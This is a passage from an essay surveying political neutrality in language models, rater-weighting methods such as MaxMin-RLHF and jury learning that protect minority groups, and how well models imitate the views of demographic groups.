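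Neutrality looks worst in the case of slavery. In the 1850s the American senator Stephen Douglas wanted settlers in the western territories to vote on whether to allow slavery, and said he did not care which way they voted. Abraham Lincoln suspected that this indifference hid real enthusiasm for spreading it. Enslaved people had no vote, so Douglas's procedure was neutral only between groups of white men.

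A model that presented the cases for and against slavery at the time might still have helped the weaker side. Southern postmasters refused to deliver abolitionist pamphlets, so an even-handed summary would have been some readers' first encounter with the abolitionists' arguments. But it would still have been a bad answer, because it would have treated whether one person may own another as an open question. This is the false balance that Sorensen and colleagues conceded in 2024. It concerns the merits of a case rather than anyone's power, so a weak group with a bad argument can benefit from it too.

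Some models have given balanced answers to questions of this kind. Fisher and colleagues asked models for their opinions on 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which forbids slavery. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, offered several viewpoints on 69% of the questions and avoided answering another 17%. GPT-4o answered 65% directly. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and a small human check found 75% agreement with its labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

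In other disputes, each side says it is the oppressed one. The Sinhalese make up about three-quarters of Sri Lanka's population and have dominated its governments, which in 1956 made Sinhala the only official language. Tamils fought a long civil war for a separate state. But many Sinhalese see themselves as a small people facing tens of millions of Tamils in India. Which group looks weaker depends on whether one counts only Sri Lanka's population or includes the Tamils in India.

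MacKinnon warns that dominant groups often succeed in presenting themselves as powerless dissenters, so feeling besieged is poor evidence of being weak. But a model's answer doesn't have to call any group the victim. It can include who controlled the army and the language of government in Sri Lanka, which supports the Tamil account on many questions about life there. It can also include the fact that Tamil rebels drove tens of thousands of Muslims out of the north in 1990, where the rebels were the stronger party.

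The argument is least useful when two marginalized groups disagree. In 2019 mostly Muslim parents protested outside Parkfield Community School in Birmingham, England, against lessons that mentioned families with two mothers or two fathers. Both Muslims and gay people face discrimination in Britain. The parents were the larger group at the school gate, while gay people had more support in equality law. Neither group was clearly stronger overall, so the argument gives no reason to think an even-handed answer would favour one of them. Such an answer could still leave out a gay pupil from a Muslim family, who may have had less power than any of the adults.

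### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues accept that inaction favours the stronger side, and cite the claim that a neutral stance in an international conflict often benefits the stronger country. This is one of several reasons they give for calling political neutrality impossible. They also argue that neutrality involves a commitment to values such as tolerance, that the middle of the political spectrum is a position like any other, and that models learn from biased text and raters. They add that a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular person a biased answer, because its answers vary.

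A weaker reason they give is that nobody can fully check whether a policy is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. That would make neutrality hard to verify, but a policy could be neutral without anyone being able to prove it.

They draw on Raz to argue that developers should approximate neutrality, and they describe eight techniques:

| Technique | What it involves | A cost they mention |
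|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | People miss information they need |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no answer | A bare fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must define "reasonable" |
| Output transparency | The model labels an answer as slanted | The answer can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | The system treats all users and similar topics alike | It ignores what a particular user needs |
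| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors each user's leaning | Users meet fewer opposing views |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's biases | Users may be influenced anyway |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many differently slanted systems coexist | Some groups lack the means to be heard |

No developer can follow all eight at once. For instance, a landlord and a tenant get the same answer under uniform neutrality, but under reflective neutrality each gets the answer they lean towards.

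Uniform neutrality is also the closest of the eight to the formal equality that MacKinnon criticizes. Reflective neutrality seems more partisan, but it might do more for the weaker party. If a model argued the landlord's case to the landlord and the tenant's case to the tenant, it would in effect give each a lawyer, and only the tenant would have lacked one before. However, the two might never hear each other's arguments.

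### Equal approval from both sides

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer definition that relies on the judgment of the people who disagree. Under this definition, an answer is neutral if it gets as much approval as possible from both sides of an issue while keeping the two sides' approval equal.

The definition has two steps. The first removes any answer if one side prefers some alternative and the other side likes that alternative at least as much. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The second step picks the answer on this frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores, which Stray and colleagues call the point of maximum equal approval. The first step matters because an answer that everybody hates would also have a small gap.

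They tested the idea on 20 contested American issues, including abortion, gun control and deportation. The ten questions for each issue came from Reddit posts and ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. Five models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a "balanced" one, with a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about trade-offs, which brought the total to 1,600 answers. Then 7,434 people in the United States each gave their positions on four issues and rated one answer per issue.

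Scores run from 0 for "strongly disagree" with the statement "I approve of this AI response" to 1 for "strongly agree". These are some of the averages over all 20 issues:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

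On average, liberals liked the usual answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama more than conservatives did. The two groups liked Grok's usual answers almost equally, but both liked the balanced answers better. The balanced answer came out as the neutral one on 60% of issues.

When an answer stopped taking people's side, their approval fell surprisingly little, by about 0.06 on average. It fell much more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on cutting police budgets. The researchers attribute this to people disliking any mention of the other side. Agreement was also fairly lukewarm, since a score of 0.68 lies between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree". Still, this is good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can often accept the same description of the dispute.

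Such an answer may not be neutral between unequal groups. Stray and colleagues cite MacKinnon's objection and give three reasons to think it rarely applies to their definition.

Less powerful groups are often minorities, and equal approval gives the smaller side more influence than its numbers would. This helps the weaker side only when it is also the smaller one. Equal approval also balances positions rather than the people a policy affects. For example, transgender people are a small part of one side in the debate over whether transgender athletes may compete in women's sports, so that side's average approval hardly changes even if all of them dislike the answer.

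They also argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides' trust, and that a society needs some source of information that everyone will use. Conflict mediators reason similarly. But people can come to trust an unfair arrangement. In his 1984 Nobel lecture, reproduced in part in *Tutu in quotes* (Williamson, 2022), Tutu explained the conflict in southern Africa by saying "There is no peace because there is no justice."

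Finally, they point out that people often dispute which side has more power, so it is safer to start by treating the sides alike. That is sensible for Sri Lanka but less so for a tenant facing a landlord with 500 flats. They accept that it may sometimes be right to give one side's approval more weight.

Equal approval also rewards the side that is harder to please. Suppose a balanced answer scores 0.68 with side A and 0.69 with side B, while an answer that leans towards A scores 0.72 and 0.62. The balanced answer has the smaller gap, so it counts as neutral. Now suppose A's supporters become more demanding and score everything 0.10 lower. The balanced answer then gets 0.58 and 0.69, while the leaning answer gets 0.62 and 0.62 and now counts as neutral, although neither text has changed.

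Either side could gain from this, but a dominant group seems more likely to. People used to hearing their own view treated as normal may mark an answer down for questioning it, while people used to contempt may be grateful for a polite paragraph. The published averages don't show whether this happens because they group people by opinion, not social position. Researchers could test it by comparing how generously members of different groups rate answers that are equally favourable to them.

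Stray and colleagues also appeal to Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people should choose rules without knowing what place they will have in society. The veil supports treating the two sides of an ordinary policy dispute alike, but it's less clear that it supports equal approval when the stakes are very uneven. Someone in 1850 who didn't know whether they would be enslaved would be very unlikely to want the answer that slaveholders and abolitionists approved of equally.

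### What the US government and AI companies count as neutral

In July 2025 the White House issued an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This is mostly neutrality of aim, since it concerns what developers intend. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, so it treats a common way of correcting for unequal power as a departure from neutrality. MacKinnon would instead count leaving the inequality alone as the departure. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 required agencies to write these principles into contracts and collect documents from vendors, but it set no score that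 a model had to reach.

AI companies have defined neutrality mainly through their own tests. OpenAI tests for five faults: dismissing a user's political view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Anthropic gives a model pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as essays for and against a party's health policy, and compares how well it helps with each. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic also says it wants people across the political spectrum to see the model as fair and to have good reason to. This is close to the trust that Stray and colleagues value. Meta has reported how evenly Llama 4 refuses requests from different sides.

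Stray and colleagues object that these tests cover only the American divide between liberals and conservatives, include no ratings by the public, and define words like "bias" and "balance" loosely. They also call the methods opaque, which is a little unfair to Anthropic, since it published its test questions and grading instructions.

All three companies check whether a model treats the two sides alike. This check would catch a serious fault, such as a model writing a better letter for the landlord than for the tenant, but it would not show who gains when the letters are equally good. To find out, a developer could give landlords and tenants the same model for a few months and record how much each group learned about the law and how often each got what the law entitled them to.

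## Weighting schemes that protect smaller groups

A developer who finds that a model serves some group badly can give that group's raters more weight in training. Whether the extra weight is fair depends on the raters' role.

### What a weight is for

In Coyne's account, raters may extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence, or hold some authority as representatives of the public. Each role supports a different way of weighting their ratings.

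If the raters' role is to extend the designers' judgment, each rater should be weighted by how well they reproduce it. A Muslim rater would then count for more only if she were better than others at predicting what the company wants. Coyne writes that, on this view, complaints about an unrepresentative pool of raters are misplaced.

If raters supply evidence about public opinion, a weight should undo the distortions of recruitment:

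weight = group's share of the population / its share of the raters

If Muslims are 5% of the population and 1% of the raters, each Muslim rater gets a weight of 5 and every other rater gets about 0.96. This raises Muslims' share of the total weight to their 5% share of the population, but no higher.

Raters can also supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a comment will hurt the people it describes. In that case, what raters know matters more than their group's share of the population. Drawing on standpoint theory, Coyne concludes that the pool should contain a wide range of people, whether or not it is proportional to the population. A few raters who have faced insults for wearing a headscarf could reasonably outweigh many who haven't, but only on questions where that experience makes their judgments more accurate.

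Raters who decide on the public's behalf get their authority from being a random or representative sample, which suggests weighting them equally. Coyne mentions one possible exception, that a minority should have some influence even when it is too small to have any under equal weights. A group that loses on every question also has a stronger claim to extra weight than one that sometimes wins.

These reasons aren't always compatible. If a group is given more say because it represents part of the public, it would make little sense to then remove its members from the pool for disagreeing with the company.

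### Multiplying the minority's votes

Take the 80/20 case, in which eighty raters prefer answer A and twenty prefer B. If the developer multiplies each minority rater's judgment by k, the two sides carry weights of 80 and 20k. With a starting model that gives both answers equally often, training leads to

odds of A to B = (4/k)^(1/β)

where β again sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows how often the trained model gives A.

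| Weight of each minority rater | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99.9999% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 57% | 95% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | tie |
| 5 | 44% | 10% | 0% |

Without a penalty, the extra weight changes nothing below a factor of 4 and reverses the result completely above it. A penalty of 0.1 makes this change only slightly more gradual. A weight of about 3.5 would then give B its proportional 20% of answers, and a weight of about 4.6 would give it 80%. The weight at which the result reverses also depends on how raters split on the question. For a 70/30 split it is 2.33, so no single weight suits every topic.

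Multiplying votes is also bad at finding compromises. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that under ideal conditions, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by how often each beats a randomly chosen alternative. This is the Borda count from voting theory, which often favours answers that most people can accept. But suppose that everyone's second choice is C, a ban only where safety requires it. A wins 80% of its comparisons, C wins 50% and B wins 20%. Raising the minority's weight lowers A's figure and raises B's, while C stays at 50%. The top answer switches from A to B, and C is never ahead.

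Extra weight doesn't add information, either. Statisticians estimate how many equally weighted people a weighted sample is worth with

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

If 20 of 100 raters each get a weight of 4 and the rest get a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 64. If the pool includes only one Muslim woman and she gets a weight of 20, the effective sample size falls to about 28, and a careless rating from her counts 20 times as much as one from any other rater.

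### Helping the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, avoids choosing a weight by following the egalitarian rule that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. The developer first decides how many groups to look for and creates a reward model for each. The developer then assigns every rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Finally, the developer trains one language model, in each round finding the group with the lowest average reward and moving the language model towards that group's preferences.

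If each side in the 80/20 case is satisfied only by its favourite answer, MaxMin gives A and B half the time each, regardless of the groups' sizes, because any other split satisfies one side less than half the time. MaxMin can also find the compromise that multiplying votes misses. If each side gets 60% as much satisfaction from C as from its favourite, MaxMin gives C every time.

In the test with GPT-2 and film reviews, the MaxMin model satisfied both groups by writing reviews that were positive and short. This was an easy case, since neither group minded what the other wanted. A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model, with GPT-4 simulating the users and judging the answers to 50 prompts. These are the averages over three pairs of groups:

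| Training | Wins over the original model, first group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, groups at 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained the MaxMin version on equal numbers of users from each group. If so, the middle row is the fairest comparison, and MaxMin's advantage for the second group is about 4 points there, not about 12.

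MaxMin works less well when the minority is very small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (*SharedRep-RLHF*, 2025) repeated the film-review test and found that the minority needed about 20% of the data before it came close to parity. Each reward model learns only from its own group, so a group with few raters gets an inaccurate one. Their alternative uses all the data to learn features that matter to everyone, then learns how much each group cares about each feature. When the minority supplied 1% of the data in a similar film-review task, the minority's average score rose from 0.590 under MaxMin to 0.687. A model with access to the minority's true preferences reached 0.808.

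In the task using school maths problems, the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted guided, step-by-step ones. The new method did better for the minority when the minority supplied 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, but worse at 15% and 20%. In both tasks the researchers gave the groups a preference in common, which suits a method designed to exploit such preferences.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, also trained separate reward models for different clusters of preferences. This narrowed the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The experiment supports the idea that a single score fails people with conflicting tastes. They call two of their three groups minorities, but each contained 20 of the 60 simulated raters, so the experiment can't show that the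 method protects small groups. The researchers also did not go on to train a language model.

### Weights that adjust during training

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar rule to methods such as DPO that skip the separate reward model. (Its method, GRPO, is unrelated to the reinforcement learning method of the same name.) Each prompt includes a label for the user's group. After each training example, the procedure raises the weight of that example's group, by more if the model's error was large, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then multiplies the model's next correction by the group's weight. It also adjusts for the number of examples from each group so that groups with little data aren't disadvantaged.

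The main test used Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced the error for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. It put more weight on the second and fifth groups, which would be Egypt and Japan if Ramesh and colleagues numbered the countries in the order they list them. Japan had the most data, with 712 examples, and China had the least, with 309, so the worst-served group is not always the one with the least data.

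Because the label is in the prompt, people in Egypt and Japan can get different answers. In the 80/20 case, each side could get its favourite every time if users state their group or the system guesses it correctly. But the training data counted the most popular option in each country as the right one, so the method could stop a model from neglecting Egypt's majority but do nothing for Egypt's Christians. Ramesh and colleagues also concede that concentrating on the worst-served group may be too cautious and lower the average. They offer a setting that trades one goal against the other, but leave open how to choose it.

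### Choosing a jury

Some decisions must be the same for every user, such as whether a website removes a comment. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, designed a method for such cases. They used 107,620 comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity to train a model to predict how each of those people would rate a new comment. The system's operator then allots the seats on a jury, usually twelve, by characteristics such as gender, race and politics. The system draws many juries with that makeup, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

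The allotment of seats can change with the topic, so that a comment about women gets more female jurors. A seat can also be reserved for someone who belongs to several groups, such as a Black LGBTQ+ woman. The system can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision, so moderators can see when the outcome depends on how they allotted the seats.

On a five-point scale, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The share of non-White jurors in these designs was 2.9 times that in the original pool of raters, which was 74% White. About three-quarters of the jurors were therefore non-White, well above the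 non-White share of the US population. The new juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

A jury that votes by majority has the same tipping point as multiplied votes. In the 80/20 case, a proportional jury of twelve has about ten members from the majority and two from the minority. The verdict stays the same if the minority gets five seats and reverses if it gets seven.

Coyne classes jury learning as a case of authority, since it matters who the jurors are. But a jury that a company selects seat by seat is not a random or representative sample, so it is doubtful that its verdicts carry the public's authority. Gordon and colleagues also give a reason based on evidence rather than authority, which is that LGBTQ+ people may know more about transphobic comments. That is a better reason to give them extra seats when the jury judges such comments than when it judges comments about, say,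 tax.

### Matching the raters' proportions

Kim and colleagues group raters by their first choice and aim to give each group a share proportional to its size, without knowing who belongs to it. Anyone who ranks an answer first prefers it in every comparison, so the group can be no larger than the smallest share of raters who prefer that answer in any one comparison. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to this upper limit. With two answers, the limit equals the group's actual size, so an 80/20 split among raters produces probabilities of 80% and 20%.

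With three answers it is only approximate. Suppose that, in the invented survey on religious dress, people who favour a ban for staff in authority prefer the safety rule to no ban, and everyone else ranks the ban for staff in authority last.

| Answer | Ranked first by | Worst result in a comparison | Share of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban for staff in authority | 55% | 55% | 42% |
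| No ban | 30% | 30% | 23% |
| Ban only for safety | 15% | 45% | 35% |

The safety rule gets more than twice its share because so many people rank it second. Kim and colleagues also prove that when there are M answers, no method using only comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share, or one fifth if there are ten answers.

In the film test, the worst-served group got 49% of its proportional share instead of nothing. The gains with language models were smaller. Compared with DPO, the worst-served group's percentage rose from 0% to 9% on the favourite-colour task, from 38% to 50% on writing style, and from 13% to 14% on level of expertise.

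The method also gives groups less reason to misreport their preferences. In the film test, misreporting raised the probability of a group's favourite by 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, but by less than 0.1 points under one version of the proportional method.

*Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) examines the related problem of how to reduce many people's rankings to a few that represent them fairly. It gives a negative result for the general case, but proves that the few rankings can match the proportions in paired comparisons when preferences are "single-peaked". Preferences are single-peaked when the options fit along a line and people like each one less the farther it is from their favourite. Opinions on how strict a dress rule should be may fit this pattern, but many disputes have more than one dimension.

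### A third group of 1%

Suppose now that 79 raters prefer A, 20 prefer B and one prefers D, and each is satisfied only by their favourite. The last column shows how many users would be satisfied if their preferences split in the same proportions.

| Rule | A | B | D | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the most popular answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Exact proportions | 79% | 20% | 1% | 66% |
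| Square root of group size | 62% | 31% | 7% | 55% |
| MaxMin | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

MaxMin gives the single rater a third of the outputs, and would give the same share to one rater in a million. A defender can fairly reply that these are the worst conditions for MaxMin, because no answer is even partly acceptable to more than one group. But such conditions are most likely on contested questions.

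The square-root rule is one way to favour small groups without ignoring size. The European Parliament does something similar by giving Malta roughly nine times as many seats per person as Germany. Few people think this gives Malta control over Europe, but how much extra weight small groups should get is a political choice that no formula can settle.

### Who makes the list of groups

These results depend on someone recognizing the third group. If a developer asks MaxMin for two reward models, it would probably merge the lone rater into one of the larger groups, and D would get nothing. Asking for three could raise D's share to a third. Gopinadh and colleagues chose their number of clusters with a statistical test, but the clusters matched the true groups only moderately, at 0.44 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Clustering by taste may also find a cluster of people who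 like short answers but miss Muslims as a group, since Muslims disagree with one another.

Defenders can reply that refusing to list groups doesn't avoid the problem. Gordon and colleagues point out that an ordinary classifier has an implicit jury, made up of whoever happened to rate the data. People can at least object to an explicit list.

Overlapping identities make a list of group weights harder to use. If Muslims get a weight of 4 and women get 1.5, a Muslim woman could reasonably get 4, 5.5 or 6, depending on whether the developer takes the larger number, adds the two or multiplies them. Treating each combination as its own group soon leaves very few people in each. The test data for jury learning had ratings from 11,262 people, of whom 54 were Hispanic conservative men.

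*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) models each rater as a mixture of a few shared reward functions, so nobody has to belong to exactly one group. The rule for combining raters is a separate part of the system, so a developer could replace proportional weights with MaxMin without retraining the reward functions. But to use a rule that protects groups, the developer still has to know which raters form a group.

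A group may also try to gain weight by splitting, just as a perspective can when every view counts equally. If every group gets equal weight, the eighty raters who prefer A can register as four groups of twenty and carry four-fifths of the total instead of half. This wouldn't work under MaxMin, since four groups that all want A are satisfied or disappointed together. Splitting would help there only if the new groups wanted different things. If half the raters insisted on a ban for teachers and half on a ban for police officers, and neither half would accept the other's answer, bans would get two-thirds of the outputs. Splitting gains nothing under exact proportions, which is a strong point in their favour.

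Developers have to watch for duplicated answers as well as duplicated groups. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding paraphrases of one answer to the training comparisons can change the other answers' scores, even if no rater changes their mind.

### Comparing one group's satisfaction with another's

MaxMin requires identifying the worst-off group, but comparisons between answers don't contain that information. A Bradley–Terry model's predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so subtracting 10 from every score in a group's reward model would leave its predictions unchanged but make the group look much worse off.

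A small shift in one group's scores can change the result. Suppose that each side in the 80/20 case scores its favourite answer at 1 and the other at 0. MaxMin then splits the outputs 50/50. If the minority's scores are both lowered by 0.2, to 0.8 and −0.2, its preferences are the same, but MaxMin now gives its favourite answer 60% of the outputs.

In a lemma, Mukherjee and colleagues identify the worst-off group as the one whose own ideal model would vary its answers most, often the group with the mildest preferences. The lemma can't hold for every set of scores, because adding a constant to one group's scores can change who is worst off without changing anyone's ideal model. Where it holds, MaxMin gives priority to people who may care least about the outcome.

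Measuring a model's errors instead, as Ramesh and colleagues do, creates a different distortion. If a group's members split evenly on a question, no model can get its average log loss below about 0.69, while the loss for a unanimous group can approach zero. The procedure could therefore keep adding weight to the divided group even after the model can no longer reduce that group's loss.

The simplest way to stop a group from gaining influence by giving low scores is to rescale every group's scores so that its favourite answer gets 1 and its least favourite gets 0. But this treats someone who might lose her job over a headscarf the same as someone who mildly prefers a tidy dress code. Giving answers in exact proportion to people's first choices avoids comparing satisfaction between groups, but it also ignores how much people care. A developer who thinks the stakes should count has to find out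 about them separately, for example by asking people what would happen to them under each rule.

### Small groups that are powerful or hateful

The lone rater who wants D could own a large company and want the model to say that employers should never face any limits. Because MaxMin ignores power as well as size, it would give that view a third of the outputs. Square-root weights would give it 7%, and exact proportions 1%. Jury learning can exclude such people from the jury, but only if whoever allots the seats recognizes their power and wants to limit it.

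D could also be the view that employers should refuse to hire Muslims. Defenders of protective weights can reply that rights should limit what the weights can decide. Constitutions often do this by placing some matters beyond any vote and leaving the rest to elections. The developer would first remove answers that deny people basic rights, then use weights to choose among the others. The limit applies to answers, not people, so someone with hateful views on hiring would still count equally on a question about bus fares.

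This is a good reply, but it needs a technical addition. If the only answer that satisfies a group is forbidden, that group's satisfaction is zero whichever permitted answer the model gives, so MaxMin scores all permitted answers equally. The developer can fix this by moving on to the next worst-served group when no permitted answer would help the first.

Rights also protect small groups in a way that weights can't. If a model must never help an employer reject applicants for being Muslim, the rule holds even if 99% of raters dislike it, and nobody has to estimate how many Muslims there are or how they feel. But someone has to interpret the rights. Opponents of a ban on headscarves at work often say it violates religious freedom, while some supporters say it protects other people's freedom from religion. If the developer treats either claim as a fixed limit, the weights no longer affect the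 outcome on that question.

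## Who speaks for a group, and how models imitate it

Under steerable pluralism, groups don't have to compete for weight in a single answer, because each can have its own. One user could ask for the view of Muslim women and another for the view of strict secularists. But someone still has to tell the model what Muslim women think, and Muslim women disagree with one another.

### Average members, spokespeople and imitations

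A developer can't put a whole group into a conversation, so something has to stand in for it. One stand-in is the average member, a statistical summary such as the group's mean or most common answer. Another is a spokesperson, someone others treat as speaking for the group. A third is an imitation, which a model writes when a user tells it to answer as a member.

*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) describes how American farmers have served as both spokespeople and data points. In 1862 a farming magazine asked readers in every town to choose a man of good judgement to report on the local crops, and the US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters were useful because they knew more than their neighbours. In the 1920s, partly because neighbours had misled some reporters, officials asked farmers to report only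 on their own farms. This turned them "from spokespeople to examples", and it began to matter whether they were typical. Random sampling eventually solved that problem, but it ended the long relationships between officials and reporters. The government used the figures mostly for its own planning, and being part of a fair sample gave farmers no say over what happened to the data.

An average also depends on who counts as a member. In 1929 Robert and Helen Lynd published a study of Muncie, Indiana, that readers took as a portrait of typical America. The Lynds left Muncie's Black residents out of the results, even for a question asking schoolchildren whether the white race was the best on earth.

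Spokespeople are often not formally appointed. The philosopher Wendy Salkin, in *Writers Are Not Congressmen* (2025), describes "audience conferral", in which someone becomes a group's informal representative because an audience treats them as one. Stanford University's *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* gives two examples: Greta Thunberg on climate change, and the only Black person in a room, whom others may treat as speaking for all Black people. People can become representatives in this way against their will. Townsend points out that listeners may take such a speaker for an insider who knows facts about the group, or for someone entitled to express its perspective. If a Muslim woman tells colleagues that she finds a dress rule humiliating, they may repeat her view as what Muslim women think.

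Users can also make a model the spokesperson for a group. When a manager asks a chatbot what Muslim women would think of a new dress code and acts on the reply, the chatbot has in effect spoken for those women.

### Elite capture

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes a phone call with Helen, a freelance journalist. She had given up a story because she didn't know what it was like to be Black, and she offered Táíwò her notes instead. Táíwò is Black, but was also a professor on the way to tenure and had no more experience than Helen of the poor neighbourhood she had in mind. Táíwò argues that this kind of mistake is common, because the facts that get someone into a position of influence also make them unlike most of their group.

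For example, US immigration law since 1965 has favoured skilled workers, which helped Táíwò's parents enter the country and gave Táíwò advantages at school. About 112,000 Nigerian-Americans have advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. An American who wants a Nigerian perspective is far more likely to meet someone from the first group. If others then defer to that person, the result is elite capture, which Táíwò defines as "control over political agendas and resources by a group's most advantaged people".

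Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but objects to the habit of deference that people have built on them. According to Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022), his complaint is that deference caricatures marginalized people and gives their elites too much power. Shared identity is also weak protection. The emergency manager in office when Flint switched to polluted water was African American, like many of the residents who drank it. The residents benefited instead from an alliance with scientists and a campaign to hand out test kits to their neighbours.

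AI developers are likely to face the same problem. The Black and LGBTQIA+ raters in the study of reclaimed slurs came from professional networks in AI. A company that hires a Muslim consultant to review answers about headscarves will probably choose a graduate with good English, who may not know what it is like to lose a cleaning job for wearing a headscarf.

Still, an unusual member can represent a group well. A lawyer's life may be nothing like her client's, but the client can correct or dismiss her. The worry about elites is therefore most serious when the people they speak for can't correct or dismiss them.

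### Speaking for people who aren't there

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asked whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are different from oneself or less privileged. Some feminists had concluded that they should speak only for themselves. Alcoff thought this retreat fails, because what people say affects others even when they claim to speak only for themselves, and because silence can abandon people who need help. She wanted speakers to examine why they wish to speak, how their own position affects what they say, whom they are accountable to and what their words are likely to do.

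A language model may have no motives to examine, but its developer and users do. Accountability is a harder problem. If a campaigner goes on television and misreports what Muslim women think, some of them will hear it and complain, but they may never find out if a chatbot does so in thousands of private conversations.

A model that refused to discuss Muslim women would be retreating in the way Alcoff criticized. A model can instead report what various Muslim women have said, without writing "As a Muslim woman, I feel...", which would claim an experience it has not had.

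### How well models imitate people

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested such imitations against people's own words. The study recruited 3,200 participants in the United States and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Members of each group answered open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society, and people outside the group answered as they imagined a member would. Four models, including GPT-4, also answered 100 times for each identity. The researchers then used six measures to check whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders' answers.

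Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for each identity. On the question about life in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of the 24 for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The measures overlap, so these are not 24 independent tests. White people had the worst result, so the problem was not confined to marginalized groups. The researchers think the models answer more like outsiders because online text rarely identifies its author's race or disability, so text that mentions a group is often by someone outside it. When asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

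The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure, which the researchers call flattening. In answers written as non-binary people, the models repeatedly described the hardship of others ignoring their pronouns. Human participants described more complicated situations, such as using both "he" and "they". Raising the randomness setting didn't solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers varied as much in meaning as people's.

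These were models from 2023. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, come closest to repeating the test on current models, though they used two multiple-choice surveys. They gave eleven open models a real person's 15-item demographic record and eight of their survey answers, then asked how that person would answer another question. They also tested three commercial models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, on one of the surveys.

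Even when given the person's own record, the open models missed 55% of the real differences between groups, and the typical difference they produced was about a fifth of its true size. They reproduced 76% of differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of differences in attitudes. Differences by religion were among those they reproduced worst. Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, yet seven of the eleven models produced a difference in the opposite direction. A simple statistical model trained on other people's answers to the same questions missed only 19% of differences, so the records contained information that the language models failed to use. The best language models, including commercial ones, reproduced about 60% of the differences on the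 survey given to all of the models.

The researchers also gave each imitated person somebody else's record. People with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. With the records swapped, the models' answers mostly followed the income in the prompt. They differed by 51 points according to that income and by 2 points according to the person's actual income.

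Other research finds the opposite error. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles but 60% to 69% of the variation in models' imitations of them. Both errors can occur together, because the share that a label explains depends on how much members of the same group differ:

share explained = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

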